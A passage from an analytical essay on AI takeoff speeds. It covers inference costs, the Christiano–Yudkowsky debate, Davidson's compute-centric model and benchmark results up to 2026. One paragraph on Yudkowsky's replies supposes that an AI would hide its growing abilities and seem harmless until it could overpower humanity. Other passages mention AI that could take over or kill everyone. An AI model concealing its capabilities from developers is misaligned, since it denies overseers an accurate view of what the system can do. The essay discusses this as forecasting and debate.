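- Training takes 10²⁵ operations, which Ord gives as the approximate amount for the main training phase of recent models.
- The cluster finishes in 100 days, an assumption made for this example, so it performs 10²³ operations a day.
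- Each token takes 300 billion operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla wrote in October 2025, estimates 100 to 600 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.
- A person gets through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, bases this on a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute.

The cluster can then produce about 330 billion tokens a day, enough for 1.4 million copies. Training the model took as much computation as one copy would use in 139 million working days.

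The calculation assumes that the cluster is as efficient at running the model as at training it. If it is only a quarter as efficient, the number of copies falls to about 350,000. The calculation also assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as one from a person. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. With those figures and the original efficiency, the cluster can run between 42,000 and 420,000 copies. The calculation estimates how many copies of a human-level AI the cluster could run if such an AI took as much computation to train and run as the model, which is not itself human-level.

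Epoch AI made a similar estimate for all the chips OpenAI was using to run its models. Its central figure was 7 million "digital workers" on tasks the models could already do, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the chips' computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, as Eder had done, would give only about 100,000. A later report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* in October 2026, estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

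So an early takeoff need not begin slowly. A developer limited by hardware in the 2010 sense would have one copy of the AI, while one limited by the hardware needed for training could have hundreds of thousands. After this first jump, much of Sandberg's reasoning applies again, because further copies require more chips or more efficient software. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so acquiring all the rest would have given them only three to five times as much as they had.

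### Models that think for longer

A developer can also get better answers by spending more computation on each one. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Another method is to run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and a program can recognise a correct answer, each success costs on average a hundred times as much as a single attempt.

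Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considered what this would mean for the first human-level AI in the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). By his rule of thumb, using 100 times as much computation per answer improves a model about as much as 25 times as much training. It also reduces the number of copies the same cluster can run from the 1.4 million calculated above to 14,000, and each copy costs 100 times as much to run.

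Ord thought the first human-level systems might therefore cost more than human workers for a while. Researchers could study them, and developers could demonstrate them to world leaders, before the systems transformed society. The second premise of the staged argument would then be true for a reason neither side considered in 2010, which is that each copy would need a great deal of computing power, even though the developer would have plenty.

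OpenAI's o3 was an early example of how expensive a model could be to run. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the organisers first estimated that its cheaper setting cost $20 a task. Ord (2025) reported in April that they had raised this estimate to $200, and he inferred that the estimate for the more expensive setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. These changes corrected the estimates and don't imply that the model had become more expensive to run. The figures do show that a system can do well on a test long before anyone would pay to use it for similar work.

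*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* uses o3's cost to question a well-known forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He expected that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. With the figures above, and 250 working days a year, it would run only about 560,000 copies for a year, even before the AI started thinking for longer. For Karnofsky's forecast to hold, the ratio of the cost of training to the cost of running a copy would have to be hundreds of times higher.

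Expensive copies could still matter to a developer. Epoch AI estimated that frontier AI companies employed about 10,000 people in total, so 14,000 copies able to do research would outnumber all of those companies' employees combined.

The developer could also use an expensive model to train a cheaper one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. A network suggested promising moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look further ahead, so the two together played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search, which made it play better without searching. Repeating the process improved it further. If developers can do the same for general reasoning, they will pay for the long thinking during training, and the finished model may be cheap enough to run in large numbers. However, most office work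 has no test of success as reliable as winning a game of Go.

### Ord and Epoch AI on whether the cost lasts

In October 2025, Ord argued that developers would increasingly have to pay for better performance each time they used a model. He compared two ways of improving a reasoning model. One was more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other was more computation during inference, when the model is in use.

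His main evidence was two graphs OpenAI had published of o1's results on AIME, a mathematics competition. About 100 times as much inference raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A graph for o3 was consistent with this, as a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

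Scaling up reinforcement learning had been cheap until then because developers had started with so little of it. It probably added about 1 per cent to the cost of training o1. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, as it apparently did for xAI's Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord therefore expected future gains to come mostly from longer reasoning. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every query.

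Two months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to calculate what models cost for each hour of human work they replaced. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they became much more expensive on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks that take a human an hour and a half, which is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

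At that length the model fails half the time. If failures are easy to recognise and repeated attempts are independent, a successful result costs twice as much, or $700 an hour for o3. Ord was cautious about these figures, which might be several times too high because METR had partly estimated the prices of OpenAI's models. He still thought there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising with time horizons. If so, practical use would fall further and further behind what the best models could do.

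Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and can be expensive at first. Its main objection is that Ord looked at models when they were new and among the best available, and developers later find cheaper ways to reach the same level. They train smaller models to imitate larger ones (distillation) and make models reason more concisely. Chips and the software that runs the models also improve.

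On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI thought that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability was falling five- to tenfold a year overall. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

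Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one much smaller experiment, performance rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

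In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He did not think that a continued rise in METR's time horizons would be strong evidence against this forecast, because scores on a test that ignores cost can improve as developers spend more on each task. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to check without good data on costs.

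The two sides are mostly describing the cost of a capability at different times. Ord's figures are a good guide to what the first user pays, and Epoch AI's to how long the price stays high. Later measurements are consistent with both. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more costly models, while Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 13 a year.

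### How long the expensive period would last

For the staged argument, the important figure is the time between the first human-level AI and cost parity. It depends on the starting price relative to a person and on how fast the price falls:

| First AI's cost relative to a person | Price halves every two years | Price falls fivefold a year | Price falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
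| 100 times | 13.3 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

An AI can have a high price in dollars and still cost no more than a human. At $120 an hour, $50,000 pays for about ten weeks of an engineer's time, so an AI that does the same work for $50,000 has reached cost parity.

An AI that started at 100 times the cost of a person would cost more than a person for over a decade at the rate of Moore's law, but for only two or three years at Epoch AI's rates. In the earlier example with invented prices, the AI also started at 100 times the ordinary wage, and research was worth ten times as much as ordinary work. If the price fell fivefold a year, the AI would be worth using for research after about 1.4 years and for ordinary jobs after 2.9, a gap of only a year and a half.

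The recent price falls may not continue at human level. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size cannot be good general agents however they are trained, and that heavily distilled models do better on tests than in practice. A cheap copy of the first human-level AI might then match its test scores but be too unreliable to take over a clerk's whole job. The developer could keep using the expensive original for research.

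## Christiano and Davidson on a gradual takeoff

If prices fall as fast as Epoch AI estimated, AI may become cheap enough for ordinary office work only a year or two after it becomes cheap enough for research. Whether people outside the laboratories would notice anything in that time depends on how much AI has already changed the economy, and Paul Christiano expected the economy to have changed a great deal by then.

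### Four years before one

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled over two. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of just under 3 per cent a year. To double in four years, the economy would have to grow by 19 per cent a year.

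The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise almost any economy that doubled in a year would pass, since it would also have doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. The table applies the definition to Hanson's illustrative path and to three invented ones, counting in whole years:

| Path | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Growth in the next year | Output multiplies over the four years by | Christiano's term |
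|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate doubles every year | 12, 24, 48 and 96% | 192% | 4.0 | slow |
| Growth rate triples every year | 3, 9, 27 and 81% | 243% | 2.6 | slow |
| Hanson's path, 2041 to 2044 | 6, 8, 14 and 50% | 150% | 1.96 | fast |
| Growth rate quadruples every year, from 3% | 3, 3, 12 and 48% | 192% | 1.8 | fast |

On the second path, the economy takes only four years to go from ordinary growth to more than tripling in a year. Christiano would still call this slow. Hanson's path, which he meant to be as gradual as the industrial revolution, narrowly counts as fast.

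Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a probable case around 9000 BC, when agriculture began. Output seems not to have doubled in the 24,000 years before then. Records from that time are so sparse that the case is weak evidence about how likely another is.

### Why a worse version should come first

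Christiano's main argument has three steps:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of a system than the system itself.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be nearly as useful.
3. People want the profits, so somebody will build the worse version first and use it.

There should therefore be AI that can make the economy grow by, say, 50 per cent in a year before there is AI that can make it double. Christiano thought years would separate the two, not months or decades. He also put the argument in terms of investment. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform it. The earlier company would have had six months of enormous profits.

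The early version may also cost more to run. In 2021 Christiano said that for almost all tasks, AI at first needs a lot of computation to do the work, and needs less as the technology improves. This supports the second and third premises of the staged argument, that AI starts out expensive and gets cheaper. It is also a reason to expect useful AI well before superintelligence.

It gives much less support to the fourth premise, that self-improvement comes after the job losses, because a worse AI researcher can come before a good one, just as a worse AI clerk can. Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and he expected AI to take over AI research gradually. On his view, cheap AI and self-improving AI would develop side by side, and the economy would already be changing quickly when research began to speed up.

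Christiano also estimated how long the last part would take. Human researchers improve AI at a certain pace, and he argued that AI's own contribution should overtake theirs when the two are about equally fast. If human-led progress doubles AI's abilities in a year, the crossover should come when AI can also double them in about a year, long before it can do so in ten seconds. If the first doubling after that point took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, all the doublings together would take two years. This supports the earlier reply to Yudkowsky that a takeoff starts at a human pace.

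Christiano allowed for exceptions, and the biggest he knew of was nuclear weapons, since no slightly worse atomic bomb came before them. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, improved so quickly because a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer might previously have held the lead. A field where companies have already invested trillions of dollars should have fewer such gains left. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

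### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano in a long online chat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

He first objected to the use of world output. In his main forecast, the economy grows by about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone. AI might barely affect output before then, because most of the economy is not held back by a lack of intelligence. He pointed out that researchers can design a vaccine in a day but then have to wait for permission to use it. Similarly, an AI that can build houses is no help where building houses is illegal. The company whose AI kills everyone might already have the technology for a fully self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later.

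Christiano replied that there is plenty to improve in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that some countries would probably allow it. He added that not everyone would have to adopt AI. Google already made up about 1 per cent of the American economy, and he imagined Google and similar companies growing to 10 or 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the definition. Regulation and slow employers would delay job losses more than they would delay a laboratory's own research, so economic statistics might give little warning, as Finney had already suggested. But the objection does not answer Christiano's argument about abilities, because a weaker AI can exist for years even if regulators let no one profit from it.

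Yudkowsky's other main reply was that people can nearly always draw a smooth curve afterwards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The curve is equally smooth in both years, but nobody following the AI's effects would have predicted the transformation.

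Yudkowsky also denied that having most of a technology gives much of its effect. He argued that no earlier cryptocurrency had both 95 per cent of the ideas behind Bitcoin and a tenth of its transactions. He made the same point with his older example of chimpanzees and humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

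Christiano thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they would make any easy change that greatly increased usefulness as soon as they found one. Yudkowsky answered that humans still prove that such changes exist, and that developers may not find the important one until late, however hard they look.

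Christiano's reply greatly weakens the comparison, but it does not establish that AI will improve smoothly, because developers can only build what they know how to build. Yudkowsky argued that somebody might spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to powerful AI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, even while the rest of the industry spends trillions on other approaches. Christiano's argument is strongest when the right approach is already well known and many companies are competing to improve it.

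The curve could also mislead people if the AI hides what it can do. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to overpower humanity. It would do best to seem harmless for a year. This argument applies only to an AI that already wants to deceive its developers, while the argument from regulation applies to any AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's view allowed many different futures before the decisive step. Yudkowsky accepted in the 2021 conversation that even one year of world economic growth above 10 per cent, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of what Christiano predicted. But if Yudkowsky was right, they might not know until it was too late to collect on a bet. Christiano later gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10 per cent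 a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years of growth at exactly 10 per cent would raise output by about 46 per cent, well short of a four-year doubling.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could check by a set date. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition in which school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano set out their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

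Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before one of the International Math Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the question, also quotes his 4 per cent for an AI that could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal unlikely, but gave more than 16 per cent to the technical ability existing by the end of 2025.

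Christiano worked out how much credit each would deserve. When two people give probabilities p and q to something that then happens, the first gains

log₂(p ÷ q) bits

over the second. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much in the first case, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much in the second. Christiano later agreed that smaller changes would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

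In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours. It had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule.

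It is less clear whether this strictly settled the bet. Christiano and Yudkowsky had started from an existing challenge that required the AI's code to be public before the competition, but Yudkowsky had set that condition aside as a foolish obstacle. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording about technical ability.

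Yudkowsky's forecast of the speed of progress in mathematics was better, though he had still given the opposite outcome a probability of up to 84 per cent. The result would be hard to attribute to a lucky choice of problems. A commenter who had been on the jury of a similar competition had warned that specialised programs could earn most of the marks in some years, for example by turning geometry into algebra, but OpenAI's model was a general one and used no such programs.

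The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because winning gold did not test whether AI would speed up research or double the economy. Before the competition, Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, but that concerns when such AI arrives, not how long takeoff lasts. The way AI reached gold fits his argument fairly well, since worse versions came first. An OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, and a later specialised system solved 27 of 30 geometry problems in a test where gold medallists averaged 25.9. However, the better version followed sooner than he expected.

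### Davidson's model

To avoid the problems of measuring output, a forecast has to measure what AI can do. Davidson (2023) tried this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020.

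"Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they tried. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the work. At the starting point, AI is therefore already close to matching human workers on cost for a fifth of mental work. Davidson valued that fifth at about $10 trillion a year, since labour earns roughly half of a world output of $100 trillion. He admitted that the 20 per cent threshold was fairly arbitrary. A few successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

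Davidson's takeoff ends when AI matches human professionals at everything, which is roughly where takeoff in the usual sense begins. His takeoff covers the years in which, according to the staged argument, the job losses would happen.

Davidson measured progress by the effective computation in the largest training run:

effective computation = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

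If researchers find a way to train the same AI with half as much computation, that counts as a doubling. He then asked how much more effective computation full automation would need than 20 per cent automation. His evidence pointed in several directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives a factor of 90,000.
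- Human brains that are 10 per cent larger go with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much computation to train.
- Some tasks may need training on work that lasts a month, while others need only a few seconds of thought. The difference could be a factor of more than 100,000.

He settled on a factor of 10,000 but considered anything from 10 up to 100 million plausible. He acknowledged that the comparison with brains is especially weak, because AI can be far better than people at some tasks while still bad at others.

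### One run of the model

In the run using Davidson's best guesses, full automation requires 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and 20 per cent automation 10³². Companies and governments realise what AI is worth when it can automate 6 per cent of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a limit. The workforce improving AI software grows by 25 per cent a year, and the workforce and equipment improving chips grow by about 17 per cent.

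With human effort alone, crossing the gap would take about 12 years. But AI also helps to improve software and chips, and it makes the economy larger, so there is more money for the next training run. If AI automates a share x of the tasks in research, the amount of research done each year rises by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

At 50 per cent automation the gain is between 2 and 8 times, and at 75 per cent between 4 and 64 times. The lower figure in each range comes from moving people to the remaining tasks. When AI does half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others. The higher figure is the limit with unlimited AI on the automated tasks, when the work left to people is the bottleneck.

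A simplified calculation comes surprisingly close to the full model. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective computation would take people three years and automates another 20 per cent of tasks. Suppose also that automation speeds up everything by the lower figure:

| Effective computation, from the 20 per cent point | Average share automated | Time with people alone | Time with automation |
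|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times | 30% | 3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 to 100 times | 50% | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 70% | 3 years | 0.9 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 90% | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Total | | 12 years | 4.8 years |

In Davidson's full model, takeoff lasts about five years and ends with full automation in 2044. In the simplified version, three-quarters of that time passes before AI can do 60 per cent of the tasks, and the remaining 40 per cent follow in little more than a year. Progress is continuous, but anyone who judged the pace by the first two years would badly underestimate it in the last.

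Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions, and adjusted the results for what he thought it left out. These are the times from 20 to 100 per cent automation:

| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, general economy | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Davidson's own view, general economy | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |
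| Davidson's own view, AI research | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |

When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median for the general economy fell to 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves less room for a large gap. It also lets developers cross much of the gap by moving more of the world's existing chips into one training run.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson considered "slow takeoff" a misleading name for this kind of forecast, and his results are close to the edge of Christiano's definition. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output in the simulations is 8.4 years. It falls to 2.4 years with two years to go and 0.7 years with one year to go. Interpolating between these figures gives growth by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.9 in the four years before the first one-year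 doubling, depending on when that one-year interval starts. The median path might therefore be slow or fast in Christiano's sense, although every improvement along it is gradual.

### Objections to the model

Some tasks may take much longer to automate than others. Davidson's equations partly allow for this, since the work left to people limits what AI can add. He also assumed that some tasks can be done only by machinery, not by people or AI. He guessed that with unlimited AI but no extra machinery, output would rise only about sixfold, and progress in chip research about a hundredfold. But his measure of takeoff runs until AI can do every cognitive task, so a few that are hard to automate could make the takeoff look long even after AI had transformed most of the economy.

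Experience with games also suggests a longer takeoff. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, Go and draughts. Davidson answered that those projects had less investment and no help from AI, and that the range of ability among paid workers is narrower than the range from beginner to champion. These replies are reasonable, but he still thought the question needed much more study.

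The model also leaves out delays in putting AI to use. Davidson expected these to be shorter in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because those businesses face fewer regulations and do not have to win over the public. He lengthened his forecasts by about 30 per cent to allow for delays and for work such as collecting data. He also conceded that AI able to overpower humanity might exist before AI had added $10 trillion a year to output. This is close to what Yudkowsky had said about economic statistics, even though Davidson expected AI's abilities to grow continuously and put the chance of a large jump around human level at about 6 per cent.

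If the gap were 100 instead of 10,000, people could cross it in two or three years without any help from AI. But if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts helping earlier. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where anyone can change these assumptions and rerun the model.

The computing power needed to run AI deserves more attention than Davidson gave it. A comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his own post about the report, notes that by default, training the AI takes about ten trillion times as much computation as running one copy for a working year. The developers in Davidson's model can therefore run so many copies that computing power for running them is rarely a limit. With the GPT-5 figures used earlier, the ratio was only about 560,000.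 If the true ratio is closer to that of recent models, the first AI able to do a task could remain too scarce to automate it for some time. However, Davidson also found that letting weaker AI think for longer could bring full automation forward by about five years.

Davidson's main forecast stops at human-level AI, but he roughly estimated that superintelligence would follow in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. AI software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he thought human-level AI would increase the effort going into it more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. Slow experiments or months-long training runs could hold this back, though he did not think they would delay superintelligence beyond a year. AI could thus take over society's work over several years and then become superintelligent within months. That short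 final period depends mostly on software improvements, which Davidson later studied separately.

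## Specialised skill, price and jobs, the record to 2026

In Davidson's model, the share of mental work that AI can do is a single figure that rises from 20 to 100 per cent. Nobody measures that share directly, but researchers have separately measured AI's skill, its price and its effect on employment. By late 2026 they had enough results to check the first three premises of the staged argument: that AI is superior only in some fields at first, that it starts out expensive, and that workers lose their jobs as it gets cheaper.

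### Hard problems and ordinary errands

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. One of the hardest is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Each question contains everything the AI needs to know about the task, and only the final answer counts. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at solving difficult problems, but not of skill at choosing them or working with people.

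Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder for AI in some ways. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, describes a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to claim back an expense by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank account. A new email changes the task while the AI is working, and the AI can clear up one inconsistency only by asking the user.

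Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, so an AI can earn credit for part of the work. *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, defines the two ways of scoring it as

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N

where N is the number of tasks and s is the credit for a task, from 0 to 1. The best system in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent but fully completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. On the tasks it did not complete, it therefore earned about 43 per cent of the credit on average.

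The same model scored 83.5 per cent on an earlier version of the benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. It could use the programs well enough, but longer tasks gave it more chances to make mistakes. The systems in the study forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their results. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

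OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial scores, because GPT-5.5 had fully completed only about 13 per cent of the tasks, and so large a jump in one version would be extraordinary. If so, Astra's score should be compared with the earlier figure of 54.8 per cent, not 20.6. Even that comparison is rough, since researchers do not all use the same tasks. *RSIAgent*, for example, reports results for the 82 offline tasks in an August release. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, so it was already faster than a person.

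### How reliability changes the picture

METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a person, are another way to describe what AI can do. Besides the 50 per cent horizon given earlier for o3, METR calculates an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter because the AI has to succeed more often. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task, the two would be related by

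horizon at reliability q = 50 per cent horizon × log₂(1 ÷ q)

If mistakes were spread evenly over time, an AI with a 50 per cent horizon of 90 minutes, like o3's, would have an 80 per cent horizon of 29 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of only 1.3 minutes. Real mistakes are not spread this evenly, but the calculation shows how an AI can handle long tasks in a demonstration and still be unsafe to leave alone with short ones.

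The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* found that many tasks people consider easy were still difficult for the systems it tested. So an AI's horizon on programming tasks may be a poor guide to its horizon in an insurance office.

An employer cares about whether the finished work is good enough. Suppose a person would charge h for a task, an AI attempt costs c, checking the attempt costs v, and the AI gets it right with probability q. If a person has to start again after every failure, using the AI saves money only when

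c + v < q × h

With h at 1.6 hours of a person's time and q at 20.6 per cent, the right-hand side is about 20 minutes. If checking takes longer than that, the employer loses money even when the AI is free. At 80 per cent reliability, checking could take up to 77 minutes. The formula slightly understates the AI's value, since a person can often finish a partial attempt instead of starting again, but it shows why an AI that matches a person's cost per attempt does not yet match it per finished job.

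Software has the same problem. A model can write code much faster than people can review it, test it with the rest of the program and release it, so a company may end up with far more code but only slightly more finished software.

Tests on paid work give similar results. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system automated 2.5 per cent of the projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from the newer systems' better supporting software.

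In November 2026, Epoch AI published the results of testing six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. One research organisation's work is a small and unusual sample, but Epoch's staff knew what they would have accepted from a colleague.

The first premise of the staged argument has thus held up very well, although AI did not master easy jobs before hard ones. It surpassed people in some demanding fields while it was still unreliable at work that an ordinary office expects of a new employee.

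### Why studies of price disagree

Tests of skill and studies of price look at the same relationship from opposite sides. Let s(x) be the score an AI gets when its user spends x on a task. METR (2026) distinguishes between reporting the score at a high level of spending and reporting the spending needed to reach a fixed score, written

x = s⁻¹(target score)

A test of skill does the former, and a study of falling prices does the latter. The price has no finite value until some AI can reach the target, however much anyone is willing to pay. Afterwards, it depends on two things:

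cost per task = price per token × tokens used per task

Early studies mostly tracked the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of models as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. That is about 19-fold a year. Across several benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the token price of a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year.

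These figures can exaggerate the saving because newer models often use more tokens. A reasoning model whose tokens cost half as much is no cheaper if it needs twice as many. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, and found that the price of a given score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They gave two other reasons why their figure was lower than Epoch AI's: their data began in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and they had many more models for each benchmark.

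The number of tokens can also fall, as it did in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example. The price per token rose almost threefold in that case, even though the work got cheaper.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year, taking into account both the number of tokens used and the price per token. Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports their most striking example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, an early o3 model answered about 81 per cent correctly at a cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, about one 725th of the price.

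Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, obtained a much smaller figure by asking how prices had changed across the whole market. One common method follows the posted price of each model from month to month. By this measure, prices fell only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They sold a better one for a similar price instead. To include that kind of progress, Zhu estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores and fitted the equation

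log(price) = constant + β × ability + month effect

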